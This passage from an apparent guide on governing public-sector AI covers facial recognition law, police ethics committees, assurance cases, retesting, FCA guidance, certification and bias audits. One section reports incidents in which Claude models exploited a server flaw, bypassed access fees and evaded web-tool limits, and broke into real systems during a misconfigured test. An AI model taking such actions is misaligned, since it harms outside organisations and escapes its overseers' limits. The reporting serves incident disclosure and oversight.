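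The court said it was not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool. It refused to admit expert reports on how well the cameras work and how much of London they could cover, because the claimants had challenged only the policy's clarity, not its proportionality. The claimants also brought no claim under the equality duty, and the judges said the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted" (quoted in Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). Page (2026) considers, in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

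Thompson went to court because the software matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The policy can be lawful and still lead to stops like this one, and the judgment sets no limit on how many are acceptable.

A good test result doesn't establish that a deployment is lawful or ethical. In Cardiff, police use of facial recognition on a shopping street was unlawful even though eight of the ten matches were right. More accurate software also wouldn't answer an objection to the police identifying people at a protest. Software that made no mistakes would identify every protester on the watchlist, which would make the objection stronger.

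### Ethics committees in British policing

Ethical reviewers can ask whether an organisation should do something that works and is legal. The College of Policing's *Governance* (2025), guidance for police forces in England and Wales, says that no force should deploy AI without ethical scrutiny. If a risk assessment indicates a high risk to people's rights, the guidance strongly encourages an independent ethics committee, run by the office of the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force. The committee should have an independent chair and include people with policing backgrounds and academics in fields such as law and computer science. Its members should represent the area's communities as far as possible. Lower-risk tools still need ethical review by a forum separate from the project board.

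Forces should also record the committee's advice and how it affected the final decision, and publish documents where appropriate. The advice isn't binding, and the chief constable makes that decision.

The guidance closely resembles what West Midlands Police already had. The force's committee, the first of its kind in UK policing, has met about every three months since 2019 to review the work of its data scientists. The committee's members are volunteers, and it has no budget or powers of its own. It can advise the force to approve a project, with or without changes, or reject it, and it can ask for more information. The commissioner's office publishes most of the papers and minutes.

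The fullest study of the committee is *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the committee's minutes and interviews with ten members, six police staff and ten community representatives. Marion Oswald chairs the committee, which is a reason for caution, although other researchers carried out the interviews and analysis, according to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*.

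### How often the advice changed a project

The best-known case is a model meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or a knife in the next two years. Police staff put its accuracy at 54 per cent, and the committee repeatedly told them this wasn't good enough. The code then turned out to contain an error, and the true figure was much lower. The police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

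At the committee's urging, the force also changed a model that estimates which known offenders will go on to commit more harmful crimes. It removed records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing, since these partly reflect whom officers choose to stop. According to one police interviewee, the model lost no accuracy. Members also asked whether any of the model's inputs could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The data scientists tested this by trying to predict people's ethnicity from the inputs, and reported that they couldn't.

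The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes later cases. After advice from the committee (by then called a panel), a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls tells callers that it isn't a person and lets them reach one. The panel worried that a model for predicting high-harm crime linked to stalking would produce too many errors, and asked the police to bring it back after more work.

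The minutes and other public documents did not systematically record whether the force followed the committee's advice, so nobody can say how often it did. One police interviewee couldn't think of a recommendation they had ignored. Another described having to "rewrite or not accept" the committee's conclusions because the wording was inaccurate, and complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for a permission they didn't need. When the force does not accept advice, the committee can do little except object again at its next meeting. In 2022 an internal evaluation recommended that the offender model include data on people the police suspected but had not charged. Committee members were uneasy about the presumption of innocence, and the two sides were still arguing in mid-2024.

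Committees also miss problems. Between September 2021 and April 2022 the offender model had an accuracy of 92 per cent, but only 38 per cent of its flags were right. Oswald and colleagues found no comment in the minutes from anyone on the committee about the fall in the second figure. Members who had trouble with the technical papers relied on a few specialists. In 2023 the committee asked for each submission to begin with a summary of the main technical and ethical points and the proposed use of the output (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2023).

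Members may also frame the issues too narrowly. Sorell (2024), in *AI-related data ethics oversight in UK policing*, found that the West Midlands committee and a national one rely heavily on the legal ideas of necessity and proportionality. One West Midlands member called this "a ritual incantation". Others wanted to hear more about what officers would do with a prediction, but the data scientists often couldn't tell them.

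### When to review, and what to require

Reviewers should see a project at the idea stage, while the organisation can still easily drop it. One police interviewee complained that reviewers had questioned whether the police should use drones at all, when the chief constable had already decided to use them. A review that starts after that decision can only improve the details.

Reviewers should see a deployment again after testing, when they can judge actual error rates, and before any expansion, because a new place or purpose changes whom the errors affect. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the Metropolitan Police's fixed cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The force plans to put fixed cameras in the West End by the end of 2026. The Croydon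 figures don't show how well the cameras would work in the West End's crowds, and a reviewer would also need to know how many people were wrongly stopped. The equality duty continues after launch, but the West Midlands committee had no procedure for bringing live projects back for review. One member thought there was a tiny chance that projects were progressing without anyone telling the committee, but was not sure.

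Approval often comes with conditions, which should be put in writing with the reasons for them. The West Midlands data scientists sometimes learned of the committee's concerns only from brief minutes, and on rare occasions fixed the wrong problem. Each condition also needs someone to show that the organisation has met it. For the council's case-note tool, which in an earlier example missed 12 per cent of reports of violence made through an interpreter, the conditions might look like this.

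| Condition | Who discharges it | Evidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider stops training its models on families' notes | The council's lawyer | A signed change to the contract | Before the tool receives any real notes |
| The tool misses fewer than 4% of reports made through an interpreter | The head of testing | 74 such reports chosen at random, with none missed | Before staff use it for these families |
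| Nobody uses the tool to rank families by risk | The director | A check of how managers use the summaries | Three months after launch, and before any expansion |

The earlier formula for tests without failures gives the figure of 74 for a miss rate of 4 per cent. If the head of testing can't meet the condition, social workers keep preparing by hand for those families.

### Advice without power

Critics of ethics review argue that an organisation gains respectability from a committee it is free to ignore. The West Midlands arrangements give this criticism some support. The commissioner's office provides the secretariat and appointed the chair. Its annual report lists the public bodies that have praised the panel but has no figure for how often the police took the panel's advice. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) also records that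 in March 2024 the chair had to ask whether a senior police officer would attend future meetings.

The committee's defenders can point to the faulty model for predicting violent crime that it helped stop, the deleted search records and the redesigned chatbot. One data scientist said that colleagues now turn down some requests because they wouldn't want to defend them in front of the committee, an influence that no record of its advice would show. These are selected successes, mostly described by people who took part. Even so, helping to stop the violent crime model shows that the committee had a practical effect. It seems to have influenced unfinished projects much more than tools already in use.

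A veto would give such committees power, but it would also make volunteers whom the public cannot remove responsible for policing decisions. A better remedy is to require the chief constable to respond to the advice publicly and give reasons for rejecting any of it. The College's guidance comes close to this, but it lets forces decide when publication is appropriate.

A single committee that meets every three months also can't review everything. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reports that researchers led by Northumbria University found 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development across criminal justice in England and Wales, 27 of them live. PoliceAI, a new national centre, has promised a public register of how forces use AI. If each entry gave the ethics committee's advice and the force's decision, outsiders could then count how often forces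 follow that advice.

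## Assembling the evidence file and keeping it current

By now the council has test results, a signed pass mark, figures on how well staff catch errors, a contract change and a list of review conditions, probably in five different places. Somebody has to gather them into one file so that an outsider can find answers without interviewing staff. After launch, the same person has to keep the file accurate as the tool, the notes and the people who use them change.

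### The AIPAS guidance for British police

Policing has one of the more complete public templates, the May 2025 guidance that CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, wrote for the AIPAS project. The guidance starts from twelve principles: lawfulness, completeness, inclusivity, transparency, proof, explainability, compellability, constructiveness, enforceability and redress, conduct, impartiality, and learning. Completeness means that the arrangements also cover partners and subcontractors. Compellability means that oversight bodies can get information without going to court, which a force achieves partly through its contracts. Proof means that the quality of the evidence should match the potential impact of using the system, or of not using it.

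Principles such as "constructiveness" are too abstract to file a test report under, so CENTRIC turns them into eight themes: the AI system, data, laws, risk, oversight and redress, stakeholders, evidence, and adaptability and learning. Each theme has separate duties for when a force procures, deploys, and replaces or retires a system, and separate questions for chief officers, users and oversight bodies. On evidence, for instance, chief officers have to consider whether anyone is responsible for keeping it, and users have to consider whether they know how to record unexpected behaviour.

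For every record, a force should decide what to keep, when to record it, how long to keep it, where the data will go, why the record is worth having, and how to store it securely in a usable form. It's easy to skip the reason for having the record. A log of every note a social worker opens also monitors the social worker, so the council should be able to say what it will use the log for.

The duties change over the system's life. When the force buys a system, it records its reasons and requires the supplier to disclose technical information, including details of the training data. During deployment, it logs and justifies every update. When it retires the system, it archives test results and decision logs in a format that will still open years later, and makes sure someone can access the archive after the original staff have left. For example, a family may ask a council in 2031 why a social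 worker missed a report in 2027, long after the council has replaced the tool.

CENTRIC expects forces to disclose information unless they can justify withholding it. It also recommends controlled access, so that an oversight body can see material that would compromise an operation or someone's privacy if the force published it.

The guidance is thorough, but it leaves each force to decide which information best proves accountability, and many of its questions can be answered with a simple yes. A chief officer asked whether staff record all relevant decisions can answer yes because a folder exists. The questions would be more useful if forces used each one as a heading and required a dated item of evidence under it.

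### Model cards, registers and other documents

Most organisations also inherit documents that somebody wrote for another purpose.

| Document | What it is for | Who reads it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Describing a model's intended uses, test results and limits | Developers choosing a model | The deployer's data, settings, staff and purpose |
| System card | Describing a model and its safeguards as the provider releases them | Researchers, journalists, large customers | What happens once a customer builds the model into something else |
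| Technical file | Showing that a product meets legal requirements | Authorities and assessors | Most of the deployer's own decisions |
| Public register entry | Telling people that a system exists, what it does and whom to contact | Residents, journalists, campaigners | Most of the evidence |
| Assurance case | Arguing from evidence to a claim about a system in a particular use | Whoever accepts the risk, and reviewers | Anything outside the claim |

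Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, partly to make developers report results for different groups of people. AI companies now tend to publish longer system cards with their major releases. Either could help the council choose a model, but neither would show that the case-note tool skips forwarded emails, because the council's provider built that part. Register entries reach the most people and easily become outdated. Two years after a pilot in Amsterdam, for example, the city's register entry still contained the claim that the model outperformed staff.

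Assurance cases come from safety engineering. British law has required a version of them from offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Unlike the other documents, an assurance case requires its writer to explain why the evidence is enough, which makes the reasoning easier to challenge. But the writer also chooses the claim, and may pick one so narrow that it is easy to prove.

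### A small assurance case

This one, with invented figures, covers the most serious hazard of the council's tool.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No more than five reports of violence a year go unnoticed because a summary left them out |
| Sub-claim 1 | The tool and its added search together leave out no more than ten reports a year |
| Evidence | None left out in 300 randomly chosen sets of notes that report violence, so at most about 1% of 1,000 a year |
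| Sub-claim 2 | Social workers catch at least half of the omissions |
| Evidence | They caught 33 of 50 planted omissions, with a 95% interval of 52 to 78% |
| Recorded doubt | Real omissions may be harder to spot than planted ones |

If both sub-claims hold, the claim follows because 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5. Anyone who disputes the result can see which number to challenge.

This doubt is serious because the tool is most likely to miss indirect remarks, such as the neighbour's "he was going off at her again", which a social worker skimming the original notes may miss too. A tester planting omissions will tend to remove reports that are easier to recognise. If staff catch only a quarter of the real omissions, they will miss 7.5 reports a year, and the claim will be false even though both tests were run honestly.

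Safety engineers call a recorded reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". Like everything else in the file, it needs an owner and a deadline. For example, the head of testing might collect remarks that earlier versions of the tool missed, use those as the planted remarks instead, and report back by March. Meanwhile, the director can see that the claim depends on an untested assumption and can limit the tool's use until someone tests it.

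### What each item of evidence needs

Every test result in the file should have the same eight fields. Here they are for the 300 sets of notes.

| Field | Example entry | Why the file needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Tool 4.2, search 1.1, instructions 7, the provider's model of 3 September | To tell whether the result applies to what staff use now |
| Date | 12 October 2026 | To check that the pass mark came first |
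| Tester | Two named social workers from outside the project | To see who had an interest in the result |
| Method | Random draw from last year's notes that report violence; both testers read every summary | So that someone else can repeat the test |
| Result | No omissions in 300; upper bound 1% | A bare "passed" can't be compared with the next result |
| Decision | The director accepts up to ten omissions a year, provided the search stays on | To connect the number with a person who could have refused |
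| Owner | Head of testing | Someone has to notice when the entry lapses |
| Expiry | 12 April 2027, or any change to the model, search, instructions or purpose | So that nobody relies on an old result by default |

Failed tests belong in the file too. If the passing result came on the third attempt, a reader who sees only that result will trust it too much.

The version field covers all the parts because a change to any of them can alter the output. The system should also stamp each summary in the live log with the same version numbers. This takes almost no effort, and it lets the council find the affected families later if a version turns out to be faulty.

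The expiry date is partly a guess. Six months is reasonable for a tool whose provider updates it often, but too short for one that hasn't changed in years. The date is there mainly so that someone looks at the entry again even if no one has reported a change.

### Why a single score is a poor summary

A board that oversees 200 AI tools won't read 200 files, so somebody will suggest giving each tool a score, but an average can hide a failure that rules a tool out. Suppose the council rates its tool out of 100 on five subjects and gives it 95 for usefulness, 92 for accuracy, 90 for security, 93 for staff training and 0 for legality, because the provider is still training its models on families' notes without a lawful ground. The council is not allowed to use this tool, yet its average is 74, which looks like a decent score.

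The score is flawed because a high mark on one subject makes up for a low mark on another. Giving a subject more weight doesn't fix this. If legality counted for half of the total, the score would fall to 46, so the result also depends on which weights someone chose. A score can even rise while the tool becomes more dangerous, for instance if better training records outweigh a worse result on omissions.

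The board can instead get a one-page list that marks each claim as holding, failing or lapsed, with a rule that the tool is stopped if any legal or safety claim fails. Good training then can't offset an unlawful contract. A rough score is harmless if the board uses it only to decide which files to open first.

### What makes evidence lapse

A test result describes one version of a system, used by certain people on certain cases. If any of these changes, the result may no longer apply.

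| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates its model | The same notes and instructions can produce different summaries | The accuracy and omission tests, before staff get the update |
| The data change, for example because the council starts importing school records | The tool has never handled notes in that form | Both tests, on a sample of the new notes |
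| New users, such as agency staff, begin to use the tool | They don't know the families, so they may miss omissions that permanent staff would catch | Training and the planted-error test |
| The purpose widens, for example because managers rank families by their summaries | Nobody tested or reviewed the tool for that | Everything, starting with the purpose statement and the legal review |

The council decides on the last two changes itself and can require a retest first, but it may not notice the others. Notes can change gradually as staff adopt new abbreviations. This is an example of data drift, a difference that develops between the data a model processes and the data it was trained on. Financial firms and others that responded to a UK consultation in 2025 described drift as a current problem, and some complained that suppliers continuously update large models inside their products in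 ways users cannot see.

### Retesting after an update

The best way to check an update is to run the old and new versions on the same items. Suppose the old version succeeded on 170 of 200 items and the new one succeeds on 172. The total suggests that little has changed, but the new version might have fixed 14 of the old failures and introduced 12 new ones. If three of the 12 are reports of violence that the old version included, the council should refuse the update despite its higher score. (Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the testers should first rerun those 12 items a few times to see which failures persist.)

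This only works if the provider keeps the old version available for a while. Many AI companies let customers stay on a specific version of a model until the company retires it. The council's contract should require the provider to use that option and to give notice of any change.

To detect unannounced changes, the council could run a weekly test on a fixed set of 50 items that the tool has always passed. If a silent update breaks 10 per cent of such cases, the chance that at least one of the 50 fails is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99 per cent. If it breaks only 2 per cent, the chance falls to 64 per cent. The weekly run is therefore likely to detect large faults but can miss smaller ones, so it can't replace the full test.

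The council's rules could be as short as this:

1. No update reaches staff until the head of testing has compared it with the old version.
2. Any new failure that could endanger a child blocks the update unless the director accepts it in writing.
3. The fixed set runs every week, and one confirmed new failure triggers an investigation.
4. A lapsed entry counts as missing evidence. If it supports a safety claim, staff stop relying on the tool for that purpose until someone has repeated the test.
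5. Each full retest uses fresh cases, because the provider may have adapted the tool to the old ones.

### Monitoring that notices in time

In an earlier example, the director would suspend the tool if staff found three omissions in a month. Checking whether that rule is as strict as it sounds takes the same kind of arithmetic as a test.

If the tool leaves out ten reports a year and staff catch half of them, they find five. The chance of finding three or more in any one month is then under 1 per cent, so the rule would rarely stop a tool that was working as expected. If an update quadrupled the omissions to 40 a year, staff would find about 1.7 a month, and the chance of finding three or more in a month would still be only 23 per cent. The council would take more than four months on average to suspend the tool, which would have left out about 14 reports by then.

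A rule of four omissions in any three months would work better. It would raise the chance of stopping the faulty version within its first three months from 55 to about 73 per cent, but cause slightly more false alarms. Both rules depend on staff noticing omissions, so the council should also have someone compare a random sample of summaries with the full notes, concentrating on families with a history of violence.

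### Anthropic's search of its own logs

Logs are useful only if somebody searches them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers when they shouldn't have. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

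After an incident, an organisation should record separately how long it took to notice and how long it then took to tell those affected. Suppose an agent sends a false report through a public agency's website, and the agency doesn't hear about it for two months. If the company running the agent took seven weeks to notice and one to report it, a stricter reporting deadline would hardly have helped if it started only when the company discovered the incident.

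A more serious group of incidents shows that a search can miss relevant transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluations in which Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, it came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January.

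Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and the test is weaker still because all four had the same cause. Planting fake incidents in the transcripts would give a better estimate of how many the scan misses. Very few companies publish this much about their own searches, and outsiders could not have identified this weakness without those details.

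An entry such as "we searched the logs and found three incidents" is therefore incomplete. It should also list the logs the search covered, those it left out, and how many planted or known incidents the search found. The council's most likely gap is a team that uses the tool through a different login.

### Withdrawing a system

The rules for withdrawal should name someone who can switch the tool off immediately without asking permission, including at weekends. They also have to cover how work continues while the tool is off. Social workers who haven't prepared for a visit by hand in two years will be slow at it, so the council needs to have them practise now and then and to plan for fewer visits.

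Someone then has to check the summaries that staff have already used. If the fault came with an update six weeks ago, the council has produced about 2,300 summaries since then. The version stamps identify them, and about 115 probably cover notes that report violence. Two people could reread those notes in a few days. Without the stamps, the council wouldn't know which summaries to check.

Bringing the tool back should require a new test and the signature of the person who originally accepted the risk. If the council retires the tool for good, the provider has to delete the families' notes while the council keeps its own evidence. The contract should cover both, because such terms are much harder to agree with a provider that has just lost the business.

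### The FCA's live testing and examples

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has long said it won't write rules specifically for AI. It has instead tried to show firms how the existing rules apply.

In AI Live Testing, firms work with the FCA while they try AI systems under real conditions. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), applications opened in July 2025 and work with the first group was due to start that October. The FCA planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each, and promised to publish an evaluation after about 12 months.

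In many of the 67 responses to the proposal, firms said that their AI projects work in a demonstration and then stall, partly because nobody knows what the regulator would accept. Respondents wanted to know whether 90 per cent accuracy is enough or 95 is necessary, and whether a system has to perform as well as people or clearly better. They disagreed about whether firms can adequately validate the most capable models. A few said that senior managers hold back because they can be held personally accountable for taking "reasonable steps" and don't know what those are. Only 15 of the responses came from firms the FCA regulates, and some of the others came from consultancies and technology companies with services to sell.

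Firms that take part in live testing can get answers to such questions by discussing a particular system with the regulator. Other firms will benefit only from what the FCA publishes. Respondents also wanted the scheme kept separate from ordinary supervision. That would probably make firms more candid, but it would put the FCA in an awkward position if it learned of a fault that was already harming customers.

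The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from supervision, contact with the industry, and the FCA's testing schemes. A parliamentary committee had recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover three areas: the Consumer Duty (the FCA's requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers) and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and to be ready to show evidence.

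A lender with a chatbot for customers in debt might file separate error rates for vulnerable customers, the name of the senior manager accountable for the chatbot, and the results of a drill for an outage of the provider's model. The drill matters because the FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). In November it reminded firms that use AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, 2026, *FCA warning on agentic AI*).

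Examples are quicker to revise than rules. The FCA's page changed again on 1 December, so a firm that relies on it should record which version it used. But examples of good practice don't establish how much evidence is enough. Nassr and Mueller (2026) note in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* that many in the sector struggle to set fairness thresholds and judge whether they are adequate.

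How strictly the FCA will treat weak files is still unclear. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warn that the regulator has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms and is likely to act on them. Lawyers have an interest in saying so, but even if they are wrong, a firm that has to reconstruct two years of decisions after the FCA's letter arrives will be in a weak position.

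### What the file costs

If an expert needs 20 minutes to compare a summary with the notes, checking 300 summaries takes 100 hours and costs £4,000 at £40 an hour (these figures are also invented). Repeating the test after every monthly update would cost £48,000 a year. Fixing the model's version and updating it twice a year would cut that to £8,000, which is another reason to want control over updates.

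Small organisations can also have too few cases to test. A council with only 60 sets of notes reporting violence each year would need five years to collect 300. It could pool its cases with those of other councils that use the same tool, then test a few dozen of its own to check that local forms and abbreviations don't cause problems. If it can't do either, it should use the tool only for tasks where an error would do little harm.

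The file's length should also be in proportion to the risk. A tool that drafts agendas for internal meetings may need only a page, and if the organisation insists on 40, staff will start pasting in old answers.

### When the supplier won't tell

The FCA's respondents said that some suppliers can't or won't disclose how their algorithms work, known biases in the training data or margins of error. As a result, some firms use only models they have built themselves. This avoids the problem, but the models are often worse, and few councils could build their own.

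A deployer can learn a good deal by testing the system's output, but testing won't reveal the next update, the faults other customers have reported, or what the provider does with the deployer's data, so the contract most needs to cover these. CENTRIC recommends that police contracts cover updates, monitoring, audit and inspection, access, and what happens when the contract ends. Large suppliers may refuse to change their standard terms for a small buyer, though several councils buying together might be more successful.

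If the supplier still refuses, the council should record the refusal in the assurance case as a doubt, along with the name of whoever decided to go ahead anyway. Directors may be less willing to accept a gap in the evidence if their names are next to it.

### Files written for show

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Those involved had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

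An AI team can make the same mistake, particularly if it writes the file after deciding to launch. An outsider may notice that the file's dates cluster in the week before launch, no test has ever failed, the assurance case records no doubts, and nobody can name a decision that the evidence changed. None of these signs proves bad faith, since a good tool may pass every test, but together they justify a closer look.

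A reviewer can also pick one of last week's summaries at random and give the council a day to produce the version that wrote it, the test that covers that version, the notes the social worker opened, and the name of the person who accepted the risk. A council that can't do this for a week-old summary is unlikely to manage it when a parent asks about one in three years' time.

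## Checking by outside assessors

The Nimrod's safety case had passed a check by the defence company QinetiQ, which the Ministry of Defence had appointed as an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the work without properly reading the reports it was meant to check. The value of an outside check depends on what the assessor examines and the terms it works under.

### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

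People often call any outside check of an AI system an "audit", but the word can refer to at least four activities, each supporting a different claim. The table shows how they apply to the council's case-note tool.

| Check | What the assessor examines | Against what | What the council may say after a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The system's output on chosen cases | A test method, and a pass mark if someone has set one | "Version 4.2 left out none of the 300 reports of violence in the test" |
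| Inspection | One workplace or installation at one time | Detailed rules, or the inspector's professional judgement | "In March, staff in this office were checking summaries against the notes" |
| Audit | Records and other evidence of what an organisation did | Criteria fixed beforehand | "Last year we followed our rules for updates" |
| Certification | The results of tests, inspections or audits | A published standard | "This product (or management system) met the standard when the certifier checked it" |

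A good result from one kind of check doesn't support the claims in the other rows. For example, the council could pass the audit of its update rules even if its social workers ignore the original notes. Someone other than the tester also has to decide whether a test result is good enough. The National Physical Laboratory measured the error rates of police face-matching software, but the police had to decide whether those rates were low enough.

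Reviews of a company's safety argument, such as those by the non-profit evaluator METR, don't fit neatly into any row. The reviewer reads the argument and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The organisation's post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything".

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of the effect on people, internal audits and regular reviews by senior management. A certification auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records to check whether the organisation meets these requirements. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

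Like the European standard on quality management, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no error rate for any system, so the organisation decides how to test and how much risk to accept. Suppose the provider of the council's tool has a written procedure to test each version on 100 sets of notes that report violence, and to release it if it leaves out no more than five of the reports. The provider follows the procedure every time, files the results and has a manager sign them, so it could well get a certificate. But a tool that misses 5 per cent would leave out 50 of the council's 1,000 reports a year, five times as many as the director agreed to accept.

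The organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. A company may hold a certificate that covers the team that builds its chatbot but not the team that builds its case-note tool, so a buyer should read the scope statement. The international rules for certifiers don't allow a company to put a management-system mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself is certified.

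A certificate still has some use in choosing suppliers. A provider with no procedure for investigating faults or telling customers about them should have trouble getting one, so checking for a certificate can help the council identify such providers before it signs a contract. Even if a provider has a certificate, the council has to ask for the test results.

### What an assessor needs

An assessor who can only send questions to a system from outside misses the same things as a deployer whose supplier won't disclose anything. Most outside checks of the most capable models have worked this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research group, points out that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally. Access is also limited, though less obviously, when the assessed organisation chooses what to show.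 If the council picks the 300 sets of notes for the test, it may unintentionally pick tidy ones, so the assessor should draw them from the full list.

An assessor's financial ties to a company are easier to rule out than friendships with its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) excludes evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally count as conflicted. Gyges says METR might have to withdraw under the same rules.

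Few people understand these models well enough to assess them, and many of those who do have worked together. A stricter rule on independence would leave fewer competent assessors, at least for now. This is less of a problem for ordinary deployments. The council, for example, could find a statistician and two retired social workers who have never met anyone at the provider.

Buyers find it hard to judge an assessor's competence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK market for AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating how far people can trust a system. The market was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and the roadmap forecasts that it will reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market.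 The roadmap is partly a plan for economic growth, and a large assurance market could still sell poor checks. The UK government promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a voluntary code of ethics for the profession, but the code won't help the council work out which firms can design a test.

Without a standard to test against, an assessor can only offer an opinion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that someone could verify, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests. The council is in a much better position because its director has signed a pass mark that an outsider can test against.

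The assessor also needs the right to publish, because otherwise a provider can keep hiring assessors until one approves, and publish only that result. Suppose an unsafe tool has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one assessor's test. A provider that hires four assessors who work independently has about a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of getting at least one pass to publish.

Evaluators have begun to write down conditions for independent AI evaluations themselves. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit research lab, follows AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for such evaluations. The standard requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they will disclose any vulnerabilities they find.

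### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It covers automated tools that employers use to assess job applicants or staff seeking promotion. The main duties, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, are that employers must commission an audit every year, post a summary of the results on their website and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, with fines that start at $500.

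The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects and divides that by the share for the group with the highest rate. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and employers may keep using a tool with a low one. As in the hiring-software audits that Raji and colleagues described, the auditor doesn't have to find out whether the tool picks good employees, and even a tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.

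In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this test. An applicant therefore can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered or is ignoring the law.

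Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the minimum under a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller then audited the city department that enforces the law and published the results in December 2025. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. Enforcement that relies on complaints was likely to be weak because applicants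 often don't know that software screened them.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department has committed to adopting most of them, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper advises employers to expect stricter enforcement, which should catch more of those that failed to post a required audit but won't change the definition that lets an employer decide it isn't covered.

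### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

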